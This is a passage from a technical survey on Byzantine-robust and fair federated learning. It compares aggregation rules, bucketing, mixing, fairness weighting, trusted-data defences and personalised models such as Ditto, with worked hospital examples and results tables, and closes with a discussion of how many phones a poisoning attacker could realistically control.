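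The table shows their results on MNIST with data sorted by class. In the columns without attackers, there are 20 clients and some digits are much rarer than others. In the columns with copying, the digits are equally common, and five of 25 clients copy one honest client's update.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Copying | Copying, bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
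| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without bucketing, the median reached 80.4% by learning only the most common digits. A search for outliers cannot catch a copied update, because the update itself is good. The plain mean did at least as well as every robust rule. Bucketing recovered most of the loss for the geometric median but not for Krum.

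Bucketing divides the expected variance among honest inputs by $s$, but if every attacker lands in a different bucket, it also multiplies the Byzantine share of inputs by $s$. With $s=2$, a rule that tolerates just under half of its inputs being Byzantine then tolerates just under a quarter of the clients being attackers. Allouah and colleagues also point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that the shuffle isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between clients in any single round. In some rounds it hardly reduces them, and an attacker does the most damage in those rounds.

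Small federations have too few clients for bucketing. With four hospitals and buckets of two, one attacker contaminates half of the inputs. With six hospitals, one attacker contaminates one of the three inputs, so the method works only if there is no second attacker.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* averages similar updates instead of random buckets. Its method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. The number of inputs to the rule stays the same.

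Suppose the sixth client in the opening example sends −50 instead of −1.0. Each honest hospital leaves −50 out of its average, so all five averages are 1.4. The attacker's average is −9.2. The median of the six averages is 1.4, the exact honest mean, whereas the median of the original updates is 1.0. Here mixing keeps the fifth hospital's contribution and still removes the attack.

A subtler attack reverses the result. If the sixth client sends −0.5, the hospitals in the main group are closer to that value than to the fifth hospital's 3.0. Their averages therefore include −0.5 and leave out 3.0, and the median becomes 0.7. Without mixing, the median would be 1.0, which is closer to the honest mean of 1.4. In the undecidable case with −1.0, two of the updates become 0.6, two become 1.4, and the two hospitals at 1.0 are equally far from both outliers. Mixing produces the two candidate answers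 but gives no way to choose between them.

For many rules, mixing lowers $\kappa$, and therefore the error, to within a constant factor of the smallest value theory allows. The breakdown point may still be lower than the best possible one.

### Cutting off distant updates

Centred clipping did well in the bucketing experiments, but it has a systematic error. A distant update keeps a capped pull on the result, so attackers that all pull the same way displace it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that this displacement grows with the attackers' share and with the differences between honest clients. Their alternative gives updates beyond a radius $\tau$ no pull at all. It minimises

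$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(\frac{\lVert g_i-v\rVert^2}{2},\;\frac{\tau^2}{2}\right)$$

over $v$, where $g_i$ is client $i$'s update. The server starts from an estimate, moves it towards the updates within the radius, and repeats.

The experiment used MNIST with 20 clients and half of the data sorted by digit. The table gives accuracy with seven attackers and uses a modified version of Krum.

| Rule | Small coordinated shifts | Copies | Reversed updates | Enlarged multiple of the honest mean |
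| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 91.9% | 92.1% | 83.6% | 57.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 91.2% | 93.7% | 31.7% | 60.6% |
| Geometric median | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.5% | 89.4% |
| Krum | 90.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 93.4% |
| Clipping (Huber loss) | 94.3% | 96.0% | 9.8% | 81.5% |
| Truncated quadratic | 91.5% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 96.5% |

The truncated loss does much better in the last two columns, but clipping remains slightly better against small shifts and copies, where the false updates look like honest ones. The truncated loss therefore removes obvious attackers more cleanly but does not help with the harder problem of telling honest clients from attackers who resemble them.

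How it treats an unusual hospital depends on $\tau$. In the example with −50, the true variance among the honest hospitals would give a radius of about 2.0 around the median. This is just enough to include the update of 3.0, and the result would settle at 1.4. But the server has no access to that variance. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the median distance to the median, which is 0.1 here, and the radius shrinks to about 0.22. The rule then rejects the fifth hospital along with the attacker and returns 1.0. Using the median distance prevents attackers from inflating the estimate, but it also prevents a single honest outlier from influencing it.

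In the same experiments, the older rules failed with bucketing once there were more than four attackers. Nearest-neighbour mixing kept them accurate with as many as nine attackers when half of the data were sorted. But it failed with six attackers when more than 80% of the data were sorted, because honest clients' nearest neighbours increasingly included attackers.

### Where gradient dissimilarity comes from

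The lower bound takes $G$ and $B$ as given. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives them for a regression problem in which client $i$ has its own true parameter $\theta_i$ and draws new examples every round. The derivation assumes that the covariance of the inputs is the identity matrix at every honest client.

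With unlimited data, client $i$'s gradient in linear regression is $2(w-\theta_i)$, so the difference between two clients' gradients does not depend on $w$, and $B=0$. With $m$ examples per round, each client's sample covariance differs slightly from the identity, which gives the losses different curvatures and makes $B^2$ of order $1/m$. Enough new examples per round therefore bring $\kappa B^2$ below 1 for any fixed $\kappa$, and the breakdown point no longer needs to fall below one half.

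This does not contradict the lower bound, because the bound's proof requires some clients to have flat losses and others steep ones, which a common covariance rules out. In the rare-disease example, a common covariance would mean that all ten hospitals see the disease equally often. More data do not remove $G^2$, since it contains the average squared distance between the clients' true parameters. In practice, clients also reuse the same records from round to round, a case that Toso and colleagues leave for future work.

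Large models may make $G$ zero by fitting every honest client's data with one model. Such a fit would also remove client drift, and it makes an attacker easier to tell from honest clients as training goes on. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that training then reaches the true optimum, as long as $B^2$ is small enough for the share of attackers. Under concept shift, no shared model can fit every honest client, so $G$ cannot be made zero this way.

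### What honest hospitals lose

Huang and colleagues conclude that distance-based rules are not applicable to heterogeneous federations at all, but measurements on real hospital data are more mixed. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three of the FLamby datasets, including heart-disease data from four hospitals and skin-lesion images from six centres. The models were simple, with logistic regression for the heart data and a linear classifier on fixed image features for the skin data.

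The table gives accuracy when every client is honest but the server guards against one attacker. All clients have equal weight. For the skin images, each type of lesion also counts equally.

| Rule | Heart, average | Heart, worst hospital | Skin, average | Skin, worst centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 70.9% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 65.8% | 44.2% | 37.8% |
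| Krum | – | – | 23.2% | 17.7% |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 48.0% | 36.8% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 49.4% | 43.5% |

On the skin images, the median lowered accuracy at the worst-served centre by almost seven points, and Krum lowered it by 26. Multi-Krum almost entirely excluded one honest centre with 1,807 training images. However, reducing a centre's influence does not always reduce accuracy. On the heart data, the median halved the Swiss hospital's influence and still raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital.

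These rules penalise clients for their distance from the others, which does not necessarily depend on size. The Swiss hospital they discounted has only 30 training patients, but among the skin centres the geometric median discounted the largest centre most, cutting its influence to 43% of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence, and accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

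Weighting clients by their amount of data created a different problem. The largest skin centre holds 53.4% of the images, so the weighted median returned that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% under the weighted mean to 43.1% under the weighted median. If the largest centre were the attacker, it would control the model.

For each attack, Malkani also ran the federation without that client, to separate the damage done by its false updates from the loss of its honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked a federation that used the unweighted median, the others lost 7.5 points because its data were missing and another 3.8 because of its false updates. The others would lose the same 7.5 points if the server wrongly excluded that centre. An excluded hospital can lose far more, up to 34 points on its own patients in the heart data and 42 in the skin data.

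A subtle attack can exploit this sensitivity to unusual clients. When one heart hospital sent updates one standard deviation from the mean of the honest updates, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points with median aggregation and only 0.3 with the plain mean, and most of this harm did not show in average accuracy.

Centred clipping did little harm to honest clients on all three datasets, and Malkani recommends it for small federations. But a rule that keeps updates from unusual clients also keeps updates from attackers. On the breast cancer survival dataset, attacks by the largest region lowered performance by 8.7 points under centred clipping and 3.6 under the median. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reversed updates ruined training under the Huber loss, which is equivalent to centred clipping.

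### False losses

Fair objectives instead give more influence to the worst-served client, so an attacker can gain influence by posing as that client. In the five-hospital example, where each hospital's loss is the squared distance from its best value, AFL settled at 1.95. If a sixth client pretends that its best value is −50, AFL moves to −23.5, halfway between −50 and the highest of the hospitals' best values. The ordinary average moves only to −7.2.

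An attacker does not need to invent data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that a Byzantine client can report any loss and any gradient. If five honest clients each have a loss of 0.5 and an attacker reports 50, q-FFL with $q=1$ and equal ordinary weights gives the attacker 95% of the weight. AFL with a step size of 0.1 for the weights gives it all of the weight after one round. Norm clipping would limit how far the attacker's update moves the model in a round, but not the direction.

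The server could cap the reported losses, but an honest client that the model serves badly also reports a high loss, and a low cap would remove the extra weight it is supposed to get. Some defences instead give more weight to clients with low losses, but an attacker can then gain weight by reporting a falsely low loss, and the poorly served client gets less weight.

### Fairis and biased updates

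Group fairness has its own form of attack. A malicious bank can train a credit model that treats men and women very differently while keeping its accuracy normal, so defences that look for poor accuracy miss it. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, limit the influence of such a client through its fairness score. The score $s_k$ is the gap in true positive rates between two groups on client $k$'s own data, from 0 to 1. With $K$ clients, client $k$ gets the weight

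$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\eta-s_j)},\qquad \eta>1.$$

If three clients have gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, then $\eta=1.01$ gives them weights of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. A larger $\eta$ makes the weights more equal. Every client keeps some weight, but a client with a larger gap always gets less. The server also clips each update to length $C$, so client $k$ can move the model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round.

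FairFed compares each client's gap with the global one, so an attacker can gain weight by matching the global gap. Trivedi and colleagues tried this attack and found that it achieved little. On German credit records, the attacker raised its weight from 0.342 to 0.349 but had to give up 79% of the bias it could otherwise have kept.

The Fairis experiments used one attacker among three clients, so equal weights would be 0.333. On Taiwanese credit records, the attacker got a weight of 0.198 when it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and 0.152 when a stronger attack lowered its accuracy by four points. But on census income records, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share at three of the four attack strengths, up to 0.343. The formula gives a client more than an equal share whenever its gap is below the average, and the honest clients there had large gaps of their own,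 so the attacker looked comparatively fair.

Reducing the attacker's influence did not reliably make the model fairer for honest clients. On the German records, their gap fell from 0.390 under FedAvg to 0.364 under Fairis, but on the census records Fairis did not help them.

All of this assumes that clients report their scores honestly. If the client with the gap of 0.8 reported zero instead, its weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.38, more than either honest client would get. To prevent this, the server would need proof that the client computed its score correctly, not just proof of who sent it. Even honest scores can mislead. Trivedi and colleagues construct a case in which every client has a gap of zero but the gap on the pooled data is 0.98. Fairis also cannot detect intent, so an honest bank whose records reflect past discrimination loses weight just as an attacker does.

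### A small trusted dataset

The impossibility results assume that the server has only the clients' messages. In *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026), the server also holds a trusted sample of 0.5% of each client's original training data. Each client sends the server a processed or artificial version of its dataset in a single round.

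The server learns one weight per client by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a logistic model on the clients' datasets with the current weights. The outer problem is to test that model on the trusted samples and adjust the weights to reduce both the model's errors and the link between its scores and a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

Wu and colleagues divided 20,798 law-school records among five clients and predicted who would pass the bar exam. The gap in the table is the difference between two racial groups' predicted pass rates. FedASL is an older method that favours clients whose losses are close to the median.

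| Unreliable clients | No defence: accuracy, gap | FedASL: accuracy, gap | Learned weights: accuracy, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 88.2%, 0.147 | 85.2%, 0.040 | 84.5%, 0.037 |
| 2 of 5 | 88.5%, 0.225 | 85.8%, 0.057 | 85.1%, 0.038 |
| 3 of 5 | 88.6%, 0.313 | 87.9%, 0.495 | 84.7%, 0.040 |

With three unreliable clients, FedASL treated the majority as normal and made the gap larger than it was with no defence. The learned weights kept the gap at 0.040 but lowered accuracy by about four points. Like FLTrust, this method doesn't need an honest majority because it relies on trusted data, here only about 17 records per client.

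The experiment did not include an unusual honest client, since Wu and colleagues split the records evenly and at random. The unreliable clients were the ones with the most biased models. They sent their original records without correcting them for bias, but they were not attackers. In a simplified version of the test, the method gave such clients a weight of zero, so it too can exclude a client that has not lied.

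The trusted sample has to follow the client's own data distribution, even if the client is malicious. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a server may not be able to obtain such a sample. If a hospital has rare patients, someone outside the hospital would have to confirm that a few of its records are genuine, and a sample of 17 might contain no rare cases.

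## Should one model serve every client?

Fair weighting and robust aggregation both produce a single shared model, so any change that helps one hospital also changes the model the others use. Personalisation avoids this by giving each client its own model, or its own version of part of the shared model.

A single model still has practical advantages. A company can give it to a hospital that took no part in training. A regulator has only one model to test, whereas if 100 hospitals had personal models, it would have to test 100, each on only one hospital's data. Every client's examples also help train every parameter, which matters most to clients with few examples. In the tests of MOON, for example, the models that clients trained alone were far less accurate than FedAvg's shared model.

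The main reason to train several models is that the best model differs between clients, but some clients also have legal or commercial reasons. Rosendal and Oprescu (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning*, give the examples of airlines that block their rivals' updates and hospitals whose policies rule out data from certain sources. If client A refuses updates from client C, leaving C out of A's average still lets C influence A indirectly, because client B trains on a model that includes C and B's next update enters A's average. Rosendal and Oprescu therefore keep separate tracks, one for A and B and another for all three clients. A and B have to train once for each track, so the clients do most of the extra computation.

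### Opposite labels for the same input

Concept shift gives the clearest case against a single model. Suppose two hospitals see the same scan, and hospital A's rule labels it 1 while hospital B's rule labels it 0. A shared model that assigns probability $p$ to label 1 has the losses

$$F_A=-\log p,\qquad F_B=-\log(1-p).$$

The average of the two losses is lowest at $p=0.5$, where each is 0.69. With a separate model for each hospital, both losses could reach zero. If the shared model has to choose a label, it is right at one hospital and wrong at the other. More data, more training rounds or a larger network would not fix this, because the input contains no information about which hospital's rule applies.

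In practice, hospitals disagree about only some of their scans. If a tenth of the nodules at each hospital in the earlier example lie between the 4 mm and 6 mm thresholds, the error rates of any shared model at the two hospitals add up to at least 10%. Fair objectives such as AFL can only change how those errors are divided between the hospitals.

A network that also receives the hospital's name as an input could apply the correct rule at both hospitals. That is already a form of personalisation, and a new hospital's name would not indicate which rule to apply there.

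### Fine-tuning a shared model

The simplest way to personalise is to train a shared model with FedAvg, then let each client continue training it on its own data. Clients need labelled examples and some computing time, but they do not have to store anything between rounds, and the federated training does not change. *FedSwitch* (2026), on classifying locations from radio measurements, describes other clients' updates as most useful early in training and when local datasets are small. Later in training, the shared model may fit a client's own conditions less well.

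A client with little data can easily overfit when it fine-tunes a model, and fine-tuning can also erase what it learned from other clients. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) tests each fine-tuned model on its own client's data and on the other clients' data. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that trains the classification head before the rest of the network. The datasets include DomainNet and Digit5, which have domain skew, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains images with different kinds of corruption.

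| Data | All layers at once: own data, others' data | Head first: own data, others' data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, label skew | 87.2%, 16.7% | 90.2%, 17.7% |
| DomainNet | 64.9%, 42.5% | 68.5%, 57.5% |
| Digit5 | 91.2%, 67.9% | 91.2%, 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 54.5%, 44.2% | 63.6%, 55.4% |

A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose the model predicts $hbx$, where $b$ stands for the shared features and $h$ for the head. Both start at 1, but this client's data require $hb = 2$. One joint gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss $\tfrac12(hb-2)^2$ moves both to 1.1, so the shared features change to fit one client. If the client fits the head first, $h$ becomes 2 and the error falls to zero, so $b$ stays at 1.

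Training the head first hardly helps under label skew, where accuracy on other clients' data stays below 18%. A hospital could not rely on such a model if its mix of patients changed.

Low accuracy on other clients' data is less worrying under concept shift. When Chen and colleagues also swapped some labels differently at each client, training the head first still gave higher accuracy on the other clients' data. But a perfect personal model would get other clients' swapped labels wrong, so that score partly penalises correct personalisation.

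Fine-tuning more layers also raises the deployment cost. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık, 2026) compares six depths of personalisation, from none to fine-tuning the whole network. It rates each depth by its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, minus its cost multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0.3, no personalisation was the best choice for about half the clients.

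Choosing one fine-tuning depth for all clients lowered the score by only 6.5% on average, compared with choosing the best depth for each client in hindsight. Using the shared model for every client lowered it by 28%. Fully fine-tuning the model for every client lowered it by over 400%, but that figure is a poor measure of real costs. The scale gives full fine-tuning a cost of 1 whatever the size of the model, so a high cost weight makes its score negative.

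### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, tie each personal model to the shared one. The server trains a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way, and client $k$ also trains a personal model $v_k$ by minimising

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2.$$

The penalty has the same form as FedProx's, but FedProx uses it to train one shared model. With $\lambda=0$, Ditto clients learn alone, and as $\lambda$ grows their models approach the shared one. For a single parameter with the loss $\tfrac12(v-\theta_k)^2$, where $\theta_k$ is the client's own best value, the solution is

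$$v_k=\frac{\theta_k+\lambda w^*}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the fifth hospital, whose best value is 3.0, gets 2.2 when the shared value is 1.4. A hospital at 1.0 gets 1.2.

How closely a client should stay to the shared model depends on how much data it has. Li and colleagues study how to estimate a client's mean from $n$ examples with variance $\sigma^2$, when the clients' true means have variance $\tau^2$. Without attackers, the best setting is $\lambda=\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. This gives the shared value the same weight as the source had in the earlier domain adaptation calculation, with $\tau^2$ in place of $d^2$. A client therefore relies on the shared value less as its own data grow.

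Ditto needs no communication beyond the usual model updates, but each client trains both a shared and a personal model and has to store the personal one between rounds. Phones that take part only once can instead fine-tune the final shared model, using Ditto's penalty for moving away from it.

### Local heads and normalisation layers

Some methods share most of the network and keep some layers local. FedPer and FedRep share a representation $\phi_B$, which maps an input $x$ to a feature vector, and give each client $i$ its own head $h_i$. Client $i$'s prediction is $h_i\phi_B(x)$.

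This design can fit opposite labels for the same scan. If a shared feature is positive for the scan on which hospitals A and B disagree, A's head can multiply it by 1 and B's by −1. Both hospitals still help to train the feature.

Each client needs labelled examples to fit its head. A linear head with 512 input features and ten classes has 5,130 parameters, including a constant for each class. This is far fewer than in a whole network, but a client with 20 examples could still overfit.

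*FedBN* (2021) keeps batch normalisation layers local and averages everything else. Such a layer rescales a feature $f$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{s}+b,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training sets $\gamma$ and $b$. Suppose the average brightness of scans is 100 at one hospital and 140 at another, with a standard deviation of 20 at both. A scan of brightness 120 at the first hospital and one of 160 at the second both give 1 before the final rescaling. If the hospitals used an averaged mean of 120, the same scans would give 0 and 2.

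The method suits domain skew and needs a network with batch normalisation layers. Its analysis assumes that feature distributions differ between clients but label distributions do not. A client can estimate $\mu$ and $s$ without labels, though a very small sample makes the estimates noisy.

### Clustering similar clients

Clustered federated learning trains one model for each group of similar clients. A client with little data benefits from the data of the other clients in its group, if the server assigns it to the right group.

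In IFCA, the server sends out several models, and each client trains the one with the lowest loss on its data. Developers must choose the number of models in advance, and clients must test every model in each round. PACFL groups clients by the directions in which their inputs vary most. It does not use labels, so it cannot separate two hospitals that label identical scans differently.

Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *FEDDAG*, combine information about data and gradients:

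1. Each client trains alone for two rounds and sends a random 1% to 2% of the entries in its update.
2. For each class, it also sends the number of examples and a few principal vectors, which summarise how those examples vary.
3. The server compares clients class by class and learns how much weight to give to data and to gradients.
4. It tries several groupings and picks one with similar clients in each cluster, while penalising very small clusters.
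5. During training, each cluster's model has two encoders, which turn inputs into features. The cluster's own clients train one encoder, and clients in clusters with plenty of examples of its rare classes train the other.

Comparing clients' inputs within each class can reveal concept shift. If two clients use the label "class 3" for different kinds of image, their principal vectors for that class will differ.

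Pramanik and colleagues tested this with 100 clients and three labelling rules. Their simpler version of FedDAG has only one encoder.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 42.9% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| PACFL | 59.8% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| IFCA | 64.6% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FedDAG, one encoder | 67.8% | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| FedDAG, two encoders | 69.9% | 88.9% | 85.3% |

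FedAvg scored about the same on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, although Fashion-MNIST is much easier, so the conflicting labels, not the difficulty of the images, probably limited its accuracy. The test favours clustering because the clients fall into three clear groups, whereas real hospitals may differ more gradually.

FedDAG's penalty on small clusters can also push a hospital with unusual data into a group that does not suit it. The principal vectors raise a privacy problem for clients with little data, because if a hospital has only one scan of some class, the principal vector for that class is a rescaled copy of the scan.

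One shared model can be a better starting point for personal models than several cluster models, even when clients have conflicting preferences. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found this for reward models, which predict the answers a person would prefer, after enough local fine-tuning.

### Fairness and robustness together

Li and colleagues argue that personalisation reduces the conflict between fair objectives and robust rules, because an unusual client no longer needs to shift the shared model to suit its own data.

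The table gives their results on FEMNIST, with the standard deviation across honest clients in brackets. TERM is a fair objective that improves on q-FFL. In the model replacement attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates until those updates dominate the average.

| Method | No attack | 20% with random labels | 80% with random labels | 20% replacing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
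| Shared model | 80.4% (11) | 77.3% (11) | 57.4% (15) | 31.4% (13) |
| Each client alone | 62.8% (15) | 62.0% (14) | 60.7% (14) | 62.0% (14) |
| TERM | 80.9% (11) | 63.6% (15) | 47.8% (12) | 29.9% (11) |
| Ditto | 83.4% (9) | 80.2% (10) | 67.2% (13) | 61.3% (13) |

Without an attack, Ditto was the most accurate method and had the smallest spread. When a fifth of the clients had random labels, TERM lost 17 points and Ditto lost only three. But clients in these experiments could tell when an attack was strong and chose a smaller $\lambda$ in response, and real clients may not be able to tell. The attacks also did not include backdoors.

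Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) object in *Back to the Drawing Board* that personalisation cannot improve performance if the global model is badly corrupted, and so depends entirely on the server's robust aggregation. The last column supports this objection, since under model replacement Ditto did slightly worse than clients that trained alone. *Fusion of Global and Local Knowledge for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) also notes that attackers can still poison the part of the model that all clients share.

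The earlier attack on the five hospitals, in which a sixth client sends −50, shows the effect of a corrupted shared value.

| Shared value | $\lambda$ | Personal value, hospital at 1.0 | Personal value, hospital at 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (mean, no attack) | 1 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| −7.17 (mean, attack) | 1 | −3.08 | −2.08 |
| −7.17 (mean, attack) | 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.08 |
| 1.0 (median, attack) | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

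A small $\lambda$ limits the damage but gives up most of the collaboration, which the hospitals can keep if the shared value is robust. Combining the two also worked on FEMNIST. With 10% of clients replacing the model, Ditto with clipped updates reached 81.3%, compared with 69.5% for Ditto alone and 79.5% for a shared model with clipping.

With 20%, the clipped shared model fell to 6.1%, but Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%, about five points more than training alone. The objection is therefore a little too strong. Li and colleagues suggest that personal models can learn useful information in early rounds, before the attack ruins the shared model.

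Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, calculate how much collaboration is worthwhile when some clients are Byzantine. A client estimates its mean by giving weight $c$ to a robust aggregate and $1-c$ to its own estimate. With many clients, their error bound is smallest at

$$c=\frac{e}{(1+\kappa)e+d^2+\kappa\Delta^2}.$$

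Here $e$ is the expected squared error of the client's own estimate, $d$ is its distance from the honest average, $\Delta^2$ is the variance of the honest clients' true means, and $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient of the aggregation rule. One simulation in the paper has 600 clients, $e=11.25$, and typical values of 4 for both $d^2$ and $\Delta^2$. The formula gives a weight of 0.74 with no attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 attackers, choosing the right weight halved the error compared with a client estimating alone.

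Allouah and colleagues find a similar pattern for classification. A client should learn alone if its data differ too much from the others', and the more data it has, the smaller that difference needs to be. But their algorithm requires every client to run its own federated training with help from all the others, which would be impractical for large models or federations.

### Robust aggregation of a shared representation

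The impossibility results for Byzantine clients assume that one model must serve all honest clients. Toso and colleagues drop this requirement in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*. In each round, every honest client fits a personal head to the current representation, then computes gradients of the representation on fresh data. It sends only the momentum of these gradients to the server, which uses a robust rule to combine the momenta from all clients.

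Suppose client A's labels follow $y=x$ and client B's follow $y=-x$, with inputs of variance 1. If both predict $wx$ and use squared error as their loss, their gradients are $2(w-1)$ and $2(w+1)$. At the joint optimum, $w=0$, the gradients are −2 and 2, however much data the clients have. An attacker's update can fall within that range and be hard to tell from an honest one.

If each client $i$ has a personal head $h_i$, its prediction is $h_ibx$. For any nonzero $b$, A and B can fit their data exactly by choosing $h_A=1/b$ and $h_B=-1/b$. Their gradients for $b$ are then zero, so an attacker's attempt to change $b$ is easy to notice.

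In the general case, Toso and colleagues bound the average squared gradient of the representation over $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\sigma^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{rep}}}{m|H|}+\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{m}\right)+\left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{|H|}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ measures the initial error, $m$ is the number of examples per client and batch, and $|H|$ is the number of honest clients. The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ come from noise in the labels and gradients, and the two $d$ terms measure the complexity of the learning problem. Every term in this bound shrinks with more rounds or more local data, but neither could remove the $4\kappa G^2$ term in the single-model bound.

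The result depends on several assumptions:

- **A truly shared representation.** One representation must suit every honest client, with only a linear head differing between them.
- **Diverse clients.** Together, their heads must depend on enough of the representation to identify it.
- **Enough local data.** Each client needs a minimum number of fresh examples per round and must fit its head exactly.
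- **Few attackers.** The coefficient $\kappa$ must be below a fixed limit.
- **A good start.** Training must begin near the true representation and stay there.

The data requirement is stricter than it looks because, in the formal theorem, $d_{\text{head}}$ is at least the number of parameters in the shared representation. The bound therefore gives little information about a network with a million shared parameters and a few hundred examples per client.

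The experiments used such networks anyway, with promising results. Toso and colleagues gave each of 100 CIFAR-10 clients images from two classes, divided FEMNIST by writer, and treated each of 139 schools as a client for predicting exam scores. Each round included five attackers, alongside 50 honest clients on the image tasks and 20 on the school task. The table shows results for Krum applied after nearest-neighbour mixing.

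| Task | Attack | One shared model | Personal heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Copies | 46.4% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST, accuracy | Small coordinated shifts | 73.0% | 91.9% |
| FEMNIST, accuracy | Copies | 70.3% | 92.4% |
| Exam scores, squared error | Small coordinated shifts | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Exam scores, squared error | Copies | 0.653 | 0.630 |

Across two robust rules and two attacks, personal heads gained 38.3 to 42.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.9 to 22.1 on FEMNIST. They reduced the error on exam scores by 3.5% to 17.7%.

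The CIFAR-10 gain overstates the improvement in robustness because each client's test data contain only its own two classes. A personal head could be right about half the time by picking between those two at random, whereas the shared model has to choose among ten. FEMNIST gives better evidence. With only ten honest clients and five attackers, personal heads stayed near 90% accuracy under copying, while the shared model deteriorated sharply.

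### Newcomers, groups and rewards

Personalisation helps most with cross-client shift, but how it helps depends on the type of shift. Local normalisation can correct for a different scanner, and personal heads can fit a different labelling rule. Under label skew, a personal model can also rely on which diseases are common at its hospital, but this makes it less accurate if the mix of patients changes.

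Personalisation helps clients outside the federation much less. A new client with labelled data can fit a head, fine-tune a shared model or choose the cluster model with the lowest loss. Without labels it can do none of these, so it cannot close the participation gap through personalisation. It could estimate its own normalisation statistics, but would have to use participants' values for the other parameters.

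Under concept shift, a new hospital's scans alone are not enough to determine which labelling rule it follows. Averaging the model heads of hospitals A and B does not help either, because they are 1 and −1 and average to zero. Someone at the new hospital has to label some scans or state the rule.

Personal models can reduce prediction bias by making accuracy more even between clients, as Ditto did on FEMNIST. They do not automatically help groups that are a minority at every client, such as the women in the earlier example of two hospitals. Bias against these groups is also harder to detect when each model is tested on only one client's data. If a hospital has 40 test patients and eight are women, one more mistake among the women lowers their accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

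Personalisation does not resolve conflicts over rewards, since a client can use the shared representation without contributing much to it. It may even make a worse model less of a deterrent, because a client with enough data could repair that model by fine-tuning.

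## How serious is poisoning in deployed systems?

Robust aggregation and personal models both limit the harm that malicious clients can do, but they reduce accuracy or require more computing time or storage. Whether an operator should use them depends largely on how many clients an attacker could control in practice.

Most experiments assume that a large share of clients is malicious. The share was 20% or 40% in the 2023 benchmark, and ranged from 10% to 48% in the 2025 systematisation by Zhang and colleagues. Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose team included two Google researchers, argued in 2021 that such shares are unrealistic for phones. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25%.

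### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attack practical against a federation of phones. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples on a phone, for instance by flipping labels, but leaves the training software alone. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the phone and can send any update. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Out of a billion phones, that is 1 million for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones.

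The main argument for such low limits is cost. At about $25 per phone, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware services and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone who managed this could probably earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could compromise a large share of phones more easily, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

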